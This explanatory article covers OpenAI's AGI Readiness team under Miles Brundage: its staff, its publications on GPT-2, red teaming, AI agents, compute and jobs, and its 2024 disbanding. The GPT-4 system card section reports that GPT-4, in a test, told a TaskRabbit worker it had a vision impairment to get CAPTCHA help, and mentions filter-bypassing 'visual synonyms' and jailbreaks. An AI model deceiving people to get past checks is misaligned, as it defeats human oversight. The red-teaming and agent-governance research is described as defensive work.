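# OpenAI's AGI Readiness team under Miles Brundage and its disbanding in 2024

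## Where the team came from, what it was for and who was in it

AGI Readiness was a policy research team at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Its head, Miles Brundage, advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for increasingly capable AI. On October 23, 2024, Brundage announced that he would leave that Friday after more than six years (Fortune, 2024), and that OpenAI was breaking up the team. The economic researchers would go to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and the remaining members to other teams.

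OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in the Obsolete newsletter article *End of an Era*. CNBC's story on the end of the team, carried by NBC DFW, described AGI as technology that equals or surpasses human intellect on a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's definition is based on economically valuable work and CNBC's on intellect, so a system could conceivably meet one and not the other.

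In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, his farewell post and still the fullest account of the team, Brundage called "AGI" an overloaded phrase that suggests a more binary way of thinking than makes sense. Being "ready for AGI" can sound like being prepared for a single day on which a machine crosses a line. He used the phrase to mean something like readiness to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI systems safely, securely and beneficially. Readiness in this sense has no single deadline, and the question comes up again with each more capable system. His team had recently been adding detail to a "levels of AI" framework, which replaces the single threshold with a series of steps.

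### From the policy team to AGI Readiness

Brundage took a degree in political science in 2010, worked for two years at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for funding energy research, and did a PhD in Human and Social Dimensions of Science and Technology at Arizona State University. From 2016 to 2018 he was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research center on large-scale risks. He had followed OpenAI since its founders announced it in December 2015, when he stayed up all night writing down what he thought it meant.

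Brundage joined OpenAI's Policy team in 2018 as a research scientist. He went on to head Policy Research, and his last title was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. He wrote that he led the "Policy Research and then AGI Readiness" teams.

In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm. Brundage said at the time, in a comment that Obsolete reprinted, that the plan had worried him at first because the nonprofit status was part of what had drawn him there. He came to accept it after looking at the details and finding that many colleagues had raised the same concern. Around the turn of 2021, a group of staff left to found the rival company Anthropic. They included Jack Clark and Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had all co-written a 2019 paper with Brundage on the policy implications of the language model GPT-2.

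Steven Adler, who later worked under Brundage, recalled in a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, that he joined in December 2020, when the company had about 180 people. Within a week or so, his manager told him that the Anthropic group was leaving. Others followed over the next two or three months. Brundage stayed, but few of his early collaborators did. Obsolete checked four papers he co-authored in 2019 and 2020 and found that of 29 authors then at OpenAI, five remained in October 2024. (The 29 may include some people counted twice, and some turnover would be expected at a startup over five years.) Brundage's own work continued from the Policy team to AGI Readiness, but the two teams were probably not the same group of people.

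Brundage was not an outsider at OpenAI. When the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Brundage was among the first to sign the staff letter calling for Altman's return. His signature is little evidence of his views on safety, since more than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter.

Policy Research seems to have become AGI Readiness no earlier than the end of 2023. Brundage's post doesn't date his second or third title, so this estimate relies on the order of events Adler recalled in The Cognitive Revolution interview. Adler worked on the release of GPT-4 until the first approvals for early use, then moved to what he called the governance team, where he helped with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. "And then ultimately," he said, "our team became AGI readiness." OpenAI announced its Preparedness effort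 only in late 2023. If Adler has the order right, the team was called AGI Readiness for at most about a year before it ended, though the work itself may well have begun before the name did.

Adler's "governance team" and Brundage's "Policy Research" seem to be two names for the same group, since each man described his as the team that became AGI Readiness under Brundage. But people at OpenAI and in the press also used "governance" more loosely, which makes it harder to tell who was on the team.

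The reason for the change is clearer than the date. By Adler's account, the governance team had been pushing three subjects: regulation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), tests for dangerous capabilities, and compute governance (policy on the computing hardware that AI needs). At some point the team "looked up", judged that policymakers were now paying attention to these, and went looking for longer-term questions. Adler was a former member judging his own team's success, and he did so in passing, but his account does explain why the team would replace an adequate name with an odd one.

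### What the team was for

Brundage described his last role at OpenAI as advising its executives and board on AGI readiness, and called it "essentially my dream job." He wrote that after taking it up, he began to think more explicitly about whether OpenAI was ready to handle increasingly powerful AI capabilities responsibly, and whether the rest of the world was ready to manage them, including by regulating OpenAI and its competitors.

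The first job, advising OpenAI internally, requires access to confidential plans and the trust of the people who make them. The second requires a researcher paid by OpenAI to think about how governments should constrain the company. Brundage left partly because he came to believe he could do more on the second from outside.

The two-part scheme was how Brundage thought about his role, and it may not have been a written charter for the team. Adler explained the team's purpose by asking what it would take, if OpenAI or anyone else succeeded in building AGI, to make sure that everyone benefited, that people could safely govern and manage it, and that the world avoided "destabilizing shocks". Fortune similarly described the team as working on policies to help the company and society at large prepare for AGI.

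The team worked on a wide range of subjects. Adler's main project in this period was on personhood credentials, a way for someone online to prove that they are a person without revealing which one. He compared the present internet to one without HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser check that a website is genuine. He argued that once AI agents can do nearly everything a person can do at a computer, websites will need a similar way to check their visitors, and that without a good one they will resort to demanding faces and identity papers. Another colleague, Rosie Campbell, worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and digital sentience, the question of whether an AI system could have experiences. A group also studied the economic effects of AI. Most of this work concerns the world's readiness more than OpenAI's, but the public record may understate the team's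 work on OpenAI's own readiness, because advice to a board generally isn't published. Brundage wrote that he had told the executives and the board "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were, but he didn't write what those gaps were.

Outsiders easily confuse AGI Readiness with two other OpenAI teams. Superalignment was a technical team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that aimed to work out in under four years how to keep AI much smarter than people safe and under control. In a statement for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to this work. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, the month both leaders resigned.

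Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, was meant to track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. When OpenAI announced the team, it named four kinds of risk: persuasion tailored to individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies disbanding it, but by both accounts senior staff in separate areas, such as cyber and biology, now run the work.

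The division between Preparedness and Brundage's people was unclear even at the time. When Nathan Labenz, the host of the podcast interview, asked about Adler's "preparedness chapter", Adler explained that he had never been on that team and had only worked on its framework from the governance side. He and Campbell had also led the governance team's dangerous capability evaluations, work very close to what OpenAI set up Preparedness to do. The main difference was that testers ask whether a model can help someone build a weapon, while the policy researchers also had to ask what a company or a government should do if it can.

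### Who was in it

Neither OpenAI nor Brundage nor any of his former colleagues seems to have published a list of the team's members. The team's size is also uncertain. Brundage mentioned managing dozens of people, but that figure covers six years and more than one team.

Brundage's farewell post ends by thanking 29 people for comments on drafts, but the list is a poor guide to who was on the team. It includes Altman, the economist Tyler Cowen and Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, none of whom worked for him, and it omits Campbell, who did.

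Pamela Mishkin is the only member Brundage identified by name and position. She led Economic Research, which "until recently" was a sub-team of AGI Readiness and was about to move under Chatterji. It is unclear from this wording whether her group had already left AGI Readiness before the team disbanded.

Adler's membership of the team is just as well established, by his own account. His biography at the research training program MATS, *Steven Adler*, does not name the team but matches the interview. According to both, he led evaluations for dangerous capabilities and for AI systems' ability to do useful AI research, then led the work on personhood credentials.

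Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for the API, the service through which outside developers use its models. She later moved to Policy Research, where she worked closely with Brundage. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that she had led a team called Policy Frontiers and that she gave the dissolution of AGI Readiness as one of her reasons for quitting. In her message to colleagues, she wrote that she could no longer see a place at OpenAI for her kind of work. She was almost certainly a member of AGI Readiness, since Policy Research became AGI Readiness and she was still there when it ended, though she did not say so explicitly. It is unclear whether Policy Frontiers was a sub-team, as Economic Research was.

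The evidence that Richard Ngo was on the team is weaker. He joined OpenAI from Google DeepMind in 2021 and worked on governance. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* calls Brundage his boss, and Data Center Dynamics calls the two men colleagues, but neither names Ngo as a member of AGI Readiness. If Brundage was still his manager in October 2024, Ngo was almost certainly on the team, because Brundage ran it.

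There is even less evidence that Yonadav Shavit was on the team. MATS's *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)* describes Shavit starting at OpenAI as a technical policy researcher and then moving to national security policy, but doesn't mention AGI Readiness. Shavit had written a PhD thesis on how to verify claims about large-scale AI training, a subject well within Brundage's interests, and appears in the acknowledgments. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that Shavit spent some time on one of Brundage's teams.

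Stories about OpenAI's departing safety and policy staff name several other people, but there is no good evidence that they belonged to the team. The best known, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked in governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he quit in April 2024. That August he told Fortune (2024) that resignations had gutted the company's AGI safety staff. He meant researchers working on techniques to keep a future AGI from causing catastrophe, a much broader and more technical group than Brundage's team. Nobody has dated the team's change of name, so it may not have been called AGI Readiness before he left. Gretchen Krueger, whom Fortune India describes as a former policy researcher, announced her departure in May 2024, so the same doubt applies to her. Sarah Shoker led a Geopolitics Team that studied how AGI might affect international security, according to her Lawfare biography, *Sarah Shoker*. That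 subject overlaps with the work of Brundage's team, but the biography does not connect the two teams.

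## What the team published and changed

In his farewell post, Brundage credited the two teams he had led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model behave harmfully before its release. He also credited them with "driving the first several OpenAI system cards", the documents that describe a model's risks, tests and safeguards, and with research on language models, AI agents, regulation and computing power. Policy Research did most of this work before the name AGI Readiness existed, though the work on GPT-2 came from the earlier Policy team.

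### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It had built four versions and released them from smallest to largest: 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained why OpenAI delayed releasing its larger models. Larger models wrote more reliably, so they were more useful to anyone who wanted to produce fake news, impersonate people in email or automate abuse on social media. Releasing a small model first gave OpenAI time to study its use before deciding on the next. The paper lists its 15 authors in descending order of contribution, and Brundage is second.

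During those nine months, four outside institutions studied GPT-2, including Cornell, which looked at how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and a center at the Middlebury Institute, which looked at how extremists might use the model. OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse there, but no direct misuse, and those people seemed to have little technical skill. They thought governments and other well-resourced groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse the model, and acknowledged that this kind of monitoring would probably miss them.

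Staging a release also only delays wider access to the technology. Before OpenAI released the full model, students at Brown University had already built and published a similar one, partly to show that it was feasible. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) described staged release as disputed but still recommended by some. She used Stable Diffusion as an example of how it can fail. Stability AI first offered the image generator only as a hosted service, but someone leaked the model itself 12 days later.

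The GPT-2 release became controversial again in March 2025, after Brundage had left. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. It had thought the only way to practice for it was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and gave GPT-2 as an example. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and preferred to learn about safety by releasing each one and watching what happened, which it calls iterative deployment.

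Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage praised most of the post but accused OpenAI of rewriting history. He wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He added that none of this depended on thinking of AGI as a sudden jump. He was more worried about the burden of proof he saw in the passage, under which concerns are alarmist and a company should keep shipping unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

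The 2019 report supports Brundage's view of OpenAI's motives. The dangers it describes are spam, fake news and impersonation, and using findings from smaller models to guide decisions about larger ones is very close to what OpenAI now calls iterative deployment. Brundage co-wrote the report, but six years before the argument. OpenAI has a better case that the caution was excessive, because the monitoring found so little misuse. But the delay was partly meant to prevent misuse, so finding little of it over nine months can't show that the delay was unnecessary. OpenAI's later experience does support its general point about learning from release. After two years of offering GPT-3 and other models to developers, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

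### Red teaming and the first system cards

OpenAI has used external red teaming for its major releases since DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The paper's reference list credits the DALL-E 2 system card to Pamela Mishkin, Lama Ahmad, Brundage, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry, which fits Brundage's claim that the practice began with his team, then called Policy Research. Early on, testers found a class of "visual synonyms" that got past DALL-E's defenses against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened the defenses before release.

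OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, is much more detailed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 experts from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education worked with early versions of the model, including one with few safeguards, labeled GPT-4-early in the card. One of the experts was Nathan Labenz, the podcast host who later interviewed Adler.

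Some testers put the same questions about weapons of mass destruction to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours without loss of accuracy. But its answers were often too vague to use, and the longer ones were more likely to contain errors. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could keep itself running, make money and set up more copies of itself without human help. Its researchers connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. The model was ineffective, but during one task it messaged a worker on the site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. The result was preliminary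 because the center had no access to the final model and could not fine-tune the versions it did have.

OpenAI used prompts written by the red teamers to train GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. A second copy of GPT-4 graded each response by using a written rubric to sort it into categories such as "a refusal in the desired style" and "containing disallowed content". OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing requests known to be harmful and for not refusing requests known to be safe. The second reward matters because a model trained only to refuse will start refusing innocent questions too.

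The released version of GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and it followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm 29% more often. These figures compare two different models, and OpenAI also used user traffic and other data in training, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from red teaming. The GPT-4 System Card lists jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards) that still worked at launch. In it, OpenAI also warns that the testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which influenced what they looked for.

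One part of the card is closer to the advice Brundage later gave as head of AGI Readiness. OpenAI had recruited forecasters to predict how the launch might speed up a race between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the model more quietly would each reduce this risk. The card does not link the forecasts to any decision about the launch date.

It's harder to say how much of this was the work of Brundage's team. The credits of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) list Sandhini Agarwal and Krueger as co-leads of the system card, Ahmad as the lead for expert red teaming, and Mishkin as the lead for economic impact and overreliance, the tendency of users to trust a model too much. They list Brundage as a contributor to the overreliance analysis, internal adversarial testing and the system card, but not as a lead. Perhaps by "driving" he meant that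 he managed some of these people.

The practice kept growing. In 2024, OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, according to its *GPT-4o System Card*. But sources told Fortune that OpenAI's own staff had just nine days to test the model's safety before launch. Using outside testers also remained voluntary. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," Brundage told Fortune in January 2026, speaking of AI companies in general.

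### The paper on AI agents

In December 2023, around the time the team changed its name, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues on AI systems that act for their users. The paper treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more "agentic" if it can achieve harder goals, work in more complex environments, adapt better to surprises and operate with less supervision. For example, a program that plays every board game expertly can handle a more complex environment than one that only plays chess.

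Brundage was one of three lead authors, with Yonadav Shavit and Agarwal. Adler, Mishkin and Rosie Campbell were among the other 13 authors. Shavit may not have been on the AGI Readiness team. The page for his talk *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems* (2024) lists him in April 2024 as a member of the Policy Planning team, and the host introduced the work as coming from OpenAI's global affairs team. At least two groups therefore seem to have produced the paper together.

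Shavit and colleagues address who should be responsible when an agent does harm. In their example, a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to let it spend money, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can blame the others. If everyone had agreed beforehand on what a careful developer, deployer and user should do, it would be easier to see who fell short.

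They proposed seven practices as a starting point:

1. Test whether the agent is reliable enough for the task.
2. Restrict what it can do, and require human approval for high-stakes actions.
3. Give it sensible defaults, such as not spending the user's money.
4. Let the user see its actions and reasoning.
5. Have a second AI system monitor it.
6. Make it possible to trace an agent to the person responsible for it.
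7. Make sure that people can always shut it down.

Shutting an agent down can leave a task half finished. If a user turns off an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations, two people now expect a meeting that may never happen. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent prepare for this in advance, for instance with a script that would tell anyone already invited that the agent has stopped. This gets harder as tasks get longer, and cleaning up after a complicated one might itself require an agent. The shutdown also has to reach any other agents that the first one has started. If the user can't or won't turn the agent off, the deployer or the data center may have to, so they need to know roughly what their customers' agents are doing, which is a risk to privacy.

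Shavit and colleagues wrote that their seven practices were not enough even for the AI systems of the time, and that none of them dealt with attackers hijacking an agent. They listed open questions for each practice, and when OpenAI published the paper, it offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on those questions.

Other researchers soon cited the paper. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) cites it for the term "agentic systems", and *The AI Agent Index* (2025) lists it among efforts to make agents' activity more visible. Its effect on OpenAI is harder to trace. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described pausing internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, the company added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and gave users more visibility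 and control. These measures closely match several of the seven practices, though OpenAI may well have arrived at them independently.

### Computing power as a tool of regulation

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2024. Brundage and Sastry wrote it with Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and a long list of others, many of them outside OpenAI. It may fall within the AGI Readiness period, but compute governance was one of the team's older subjects.

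AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). The paper argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons. Training a leading model can take thousands of specialized chips in a large data center that uses a great deal of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to hand over, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from spreading. Compute is also easy to measure, report and verify. Finally, only a few companies dominate key steps of the supply chain, such as chip design, chip fabrication and the production of lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

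These properties let governments see who is developing advanced AI and influence who can build it. A government could require companies to report very large training runs, or require chip makers to record their major customers. It could also give academic researchers access to computing power they couldn't otherwise afford, or deny chips to a rival country through export controls.

The argument depends on dangerous AI needing a lot of computing power. If better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model on fewer chips, a fixed reporting threshold will miss it. The same powers could let a government favor some companies over others or monitor legitimate work.

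### The estimate of jobs affected

The economics group's best-known work is a paper from March 2023, revised that August. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of American work language models might affect. Its title plays on "generative pretrained transformers" and "general-purpose technologies", such as electricity. Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Mishkin were at OpenAI, Manning also had a post at OpenResearch, and their co-author Daniel Rock was at the University of Pennsylvania. Mishkin later led Economic Research within AGI Readiness.

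"GPTs are GPTs" breaks occupations down into tasks and assesses whether a language model, alone or with software built on it, could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. Both people and GPT-4 scored the tasks. By this measure, around 80% of US workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected.

"Affected" here can mean that a worker gets more done, or that an employer needs fewer workers. The paper does not predict when companies would adopt the technology, and its scores rest on judgments about what models could do in 2023. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records to study actual employment and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones.

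### The levels of AI

When he left, Brundage described only one item in this section, the "levels of AI" framework, as recent work of his team. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale of five levels: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a highly educated person, agents that take actions, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organization. OpenAI thought it was at the first level and close to the second.

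Researchers at Google DeepMind had published their own version of the idea, *Levels of AGI*, in November 2023, and the agents paper cited it. Little is known about what Brundage's team added. He hoped to publish a paper on the subject with OpenAI, but it is unclear whether one came out. The underlying view survived at the company. The 2025 post that Brundage attacked over GPT-2 describes the first AGI as just one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, much like his own objection to the term "AGI".

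### Shared credit and private advice

Nearly everything the team published was joint work. The GPT-4 credits name more than 40 people under system card and broader impacts analysis alone. The agents paper has 16 authors, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which Brundage also co-wrote, has 24, most of them from outside OpenAI. Long author lists don't show how much of the work the team did, and a manager's influence may not appear in the credits at all.

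The team's publications don't include Brundage's private advice to OpenAI's executives and board, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed any decisions. OpenAI also reviewed what its researchers could publish, and Brundage cited the limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving.

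## What Brundage, his colleagues and OpenAI said when the team ended

On October 23, 2024, Brundage explained his departure in his long Substack post and a shorter message to colleagues, which he shared on X.

OpenAI had recently lost several of its most senior people. On September 25, chief technology officer Mira Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, said they were leaving. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, reported that Altman called the departures amicable and uncoordinated. The company was also planning to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A spokesman told Fortune that the nonprofit would continue to exist but did not explain its future role.

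In early October, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. It expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. Obsolete cited press reports from the time that OpenAI had to restructure as a for-profit public benefit corporation to keep the new money. In September, however, OpenAI had announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board.

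Brundage did not mention the restructuring, the funding round or the executives' departures in his post.

### His three reasons

Brundage gave three overlapping reasons for leaving and found it hard to say which was the most important.

Brundage said he was leaving partly because he had no time at OpenAI for some of the research he thought important, and he believed part of it would have more impact if he did it outside the industry. He also found it hard to publish on everything he cared about, because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its output from so many angles. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of the company's publication review policy, though he hadn't always agreed with its stance. He wrote that, for him, "the constraints have become too much."

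In the Fortune article *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) took this to mean that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on Brundage's research. That may be right, but Brundage didn't write that the rules had become stricter. He blamed the company's high profile, which could make reviewers slower and more cautious under the same rules. He also didn't name any paper that OpenAI had blocked or changed.

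He also wanted to be less biased. He found it difficult to be impartial about an organization while working closely with its people every day, and was sure that some bias had affected his analysis. Even when his analysis was unbiased, his employer affected how others heard it. He thought policymakers needed to act faster on AI, for example, but people often dismiss such warnings as hype when they come from a company that sells AI.

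This mattered more to him than it once would have. A few years earlier he had told effective altruists that forecasting when AI will reach certain abilities might not be the best use of their time, because many good policies don't depend on the exact date. He had since decided that most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent. Someone who believes that and wants to persuade policymakers has a good reason to leave an AI company, even if he has no quarrel with it.

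Finally, he had done much of what he set out to do. He had given OpenAI's leaders his advice and thought he could now achieve more from outside. Obsolete quotes an X user who argued that Brundage would surely have new things to tell the executives in future, so if he had finished advising them, he must have seen that they weren't listening. But he could have had more to say and still expected outside work to achieve more. This is still the least convincing of his reasons, because if the question of readiness comes up again with each more capable system, as he believed, nobody can finish giving advice on it.

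### "Not ready" and "on track"

In the most quoted line of the post, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't either. He added that this was a separate question from whether they were on track to be ready at the relevant time.

He wrote that the answer to the second question would depend on how OpenAI's safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed the company's incentives, how AI capabilities advanced and how hard safety turned out to be. He called recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction, but he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

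Brundage also left unclear what OpenAI wasn't ready for. He defined readiness so broadly that he could have meant the company's next model or systems many years away. The phrase "at the relevant time" suggests he was thinking mainly of later, much more powerful systems, so he probably wasn't warning that OpenAI was about to release something it couldn't handle.

He was more specific about the world's readiness. He expected that within a few years at most, dozens of companies would have AI systems capable of posing catastrophic risks, which left little time to set up new institutions. Companies also had reasons to cut corners, because each assumed its rivals would do so to get ahead and none could reliably check a rival's claims about safety. The US government office that oversees exports of advanced chips was badly short of staff and money.

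Brundage thought the existing ideas about international competition were especially poor. He argued that wanting democracies to race against autocracies, as some people did, would encourage more corner-cutting and make an attack on Taiwan more likely, because the island is central to the chip supply chain. He expected Western countries to stay well ahead of China, but thought autocratic countries had enough hardware and know-how to build very sophisticated systems, so the two sides would have to cooperate.

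Brundage doubted that OpenAI's leaders would find his verdict controversial. If he was right, they accepted that the company was not ready for the technology it was trying to build. His view has some support, because Altman and Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, were among those who commented on drafts of the post, and OpenAI's public statement did not dispute the verdict. Their involvement also makes the post a less certain guide to what Brundage thought in private, since people tend to soften what they show their boss.

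### Who decided to end the team

Brundage described the team's end in two sentences. He wrote that the economists would move under Chatterji and everyone else to other teams, and that he was working with Joshua Achiam to move some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building. He didn't name those projects or the teams that would take the remaining staff. He also didn't say who had decided to break up the team, or whether his leaving was the cause.

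OpenAI may have seen little point in keeping the team after Brundage left. Or it may have planned the reorganization first, and that plan could have helped push him out.

Meyer leaned toward the second explanation. By his account, OpenAI had gradually narrowed Brundage's job while hiring policy staff with more political experience. Anna Makanju had worked on national security in the Obama administration, Chris Lehane was a veteran political operative, and Chatterji had advised both the Obama and Biden White Houses. People in Silicon Valley call it "getting layered" when a company puts senior hires above an early employee. Meyer suggested that losing the economists to Chatterji may have been the "final straw". Brundage did not immediately respond to his requests for comment.

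Brundage's remark that the economists were part of his team "until recently" gives this theory a little support, but he never complained of losing them. Meyer also described the narrowed job as dealing only with a potential superhuman AGI, which doesn't fit how Brundage used the term or his team's work on the economy and AI agents.

heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence* reports that OpenAI gave no reasons for dissolving the team. The statement a spokesperson gave CNBC didn't mention the team. In it, OpenAI said it fully supported Brundage's decision to do policy research outside the industry, was "deeply grateful" for his contributions and expected him to have an impact "on a wider scale".

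OpenAI also offered funding, API credits and early access to its models for his next project, a nonprofit that he planned to start or join, and assured him that it would not review his work before publication. That promise would have dealt with his complaint about publishing, but taking OpenAI's money would have brought back the problem of bias. Brundage appreciated the offer but hadn't decided whether to accept it, and wanted to choose with his future collaborators. The offer is only weak evidence that the two sides parted on good terms, because a company with billions of dollars risked little by making it.

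### Did OpenAI shut down a safety team?

Many news outlets presented the story as another loss for AI safety at OpenAI. CNBC called AGI Readiness "another safety team" in its headline, and Rafieyan's Business Insider article, *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI*, placed Brundage in a series of departing safety researchers.

The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* goes further. It describes the team as responsible for developing safeguards around advanced AI and reports that Brundage expressed serious concerns about the shutdown, but his post expresses none. The quotation it gives as evidence is his verdict on the readiness of AI companies and the world, and doesn't address the team's closure.

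Overall, the post doesn't read like a protest. Brundage considered whether people should work at OpenAI and answered "in many/most cases, yes". He particularly recommended jobs in safety and security, but also thought people building more capable models or products could use their influence to make them safer. He was excited to see OpenAI put more into its safety culture and processes. When he wrote about companies neglecting safety, he noted he didn't mean OpenAI specifically.

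Brundage made no accusations like those of Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team and left in May. Leike wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

In his message to colleagues, which Obsolete reprints, Brundage wrote that they had limited time to improve OpenAI's culture and processes before much more powerful AI arrived, and that the company would make bad decisions if they gave in to groupthink. He said they had an obligation to speak up. Some had told him they were sad to lose someone willing to raise concerns, and he took this to mean they thought doing so had serious downsides. He believed people usually overestimate those downsides. Still, it doesn't reflect well on a company's culture if staff think only certain colleagues can raise concerns.

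The team mostly did policy research, though some of its members had also tested models for dangerous capabilities, so "safety team" describes it only loosely. The team was shut down, but the announced plan was to reassign its members, and Brundage mentioned no layoffs.

Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, made a fuller case that the team's end was part of a pattern. In May 2024, the month OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, the public learned that departing employees would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed lifelong agreements not to criticize the company. In July OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, the head of Preparedness, to a job on AI reasoning, though it told CNBC that he would still work on safety. The company also opposed SB 1047, a California bill that Lovely describes as the first major binding AI safety bill in the country. The governor vetoed it less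 than a month before Brundage's announcement.

Lovely also wrote, citing Fortune, that more than half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left within a few months. That slightly overstates the figure. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported an estimate by one former employee, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, that nearly half had gone, leaving about 16 of some 30 people.

Lovely suggested why Brundage's post was so mild. A public attack puts pressure on a company but also discourages safety-minded people from applying there, so someone who thought OpenAI's culture could still improve might keep his criticisms to himself. As indirect evidence, Lovely cited Brundage's remark that culture is particularly important at AI companies because regulation leaves so many decisions to their staff.

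Brundage may well have thought this way. But if a mild post can be a sign of hidden discontent, almost nothing in it could count against the theory. Lovely accepted that Brundage might have few complaints and be optimistic about OpenAI. Lovely's argument about the company is better, because it doesn't require guessing what anyone privately thought. OpenAI disbanded two teams concerned with the long-term future of AI within about five months, and the leaders of both left.

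Brundage complained in general terms that he couldn't publish on every topic important to him, and the topics he planned to study next included taxes, the future of work and how to spread AI's benefits. At least one later article, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, treats his comments less carefully, as a suggestion that OpenAI was restricting what he could say about AI's risks.

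### Rosie Campbell and Richard Ngo

Campbell left OpenAI late in 2024 after almost three and a half years. She linked her departure to the team's end much more directly than Brundage had, and told colleagues she believed she could do more for OpenAI's mission from outside. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she testified about the team in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

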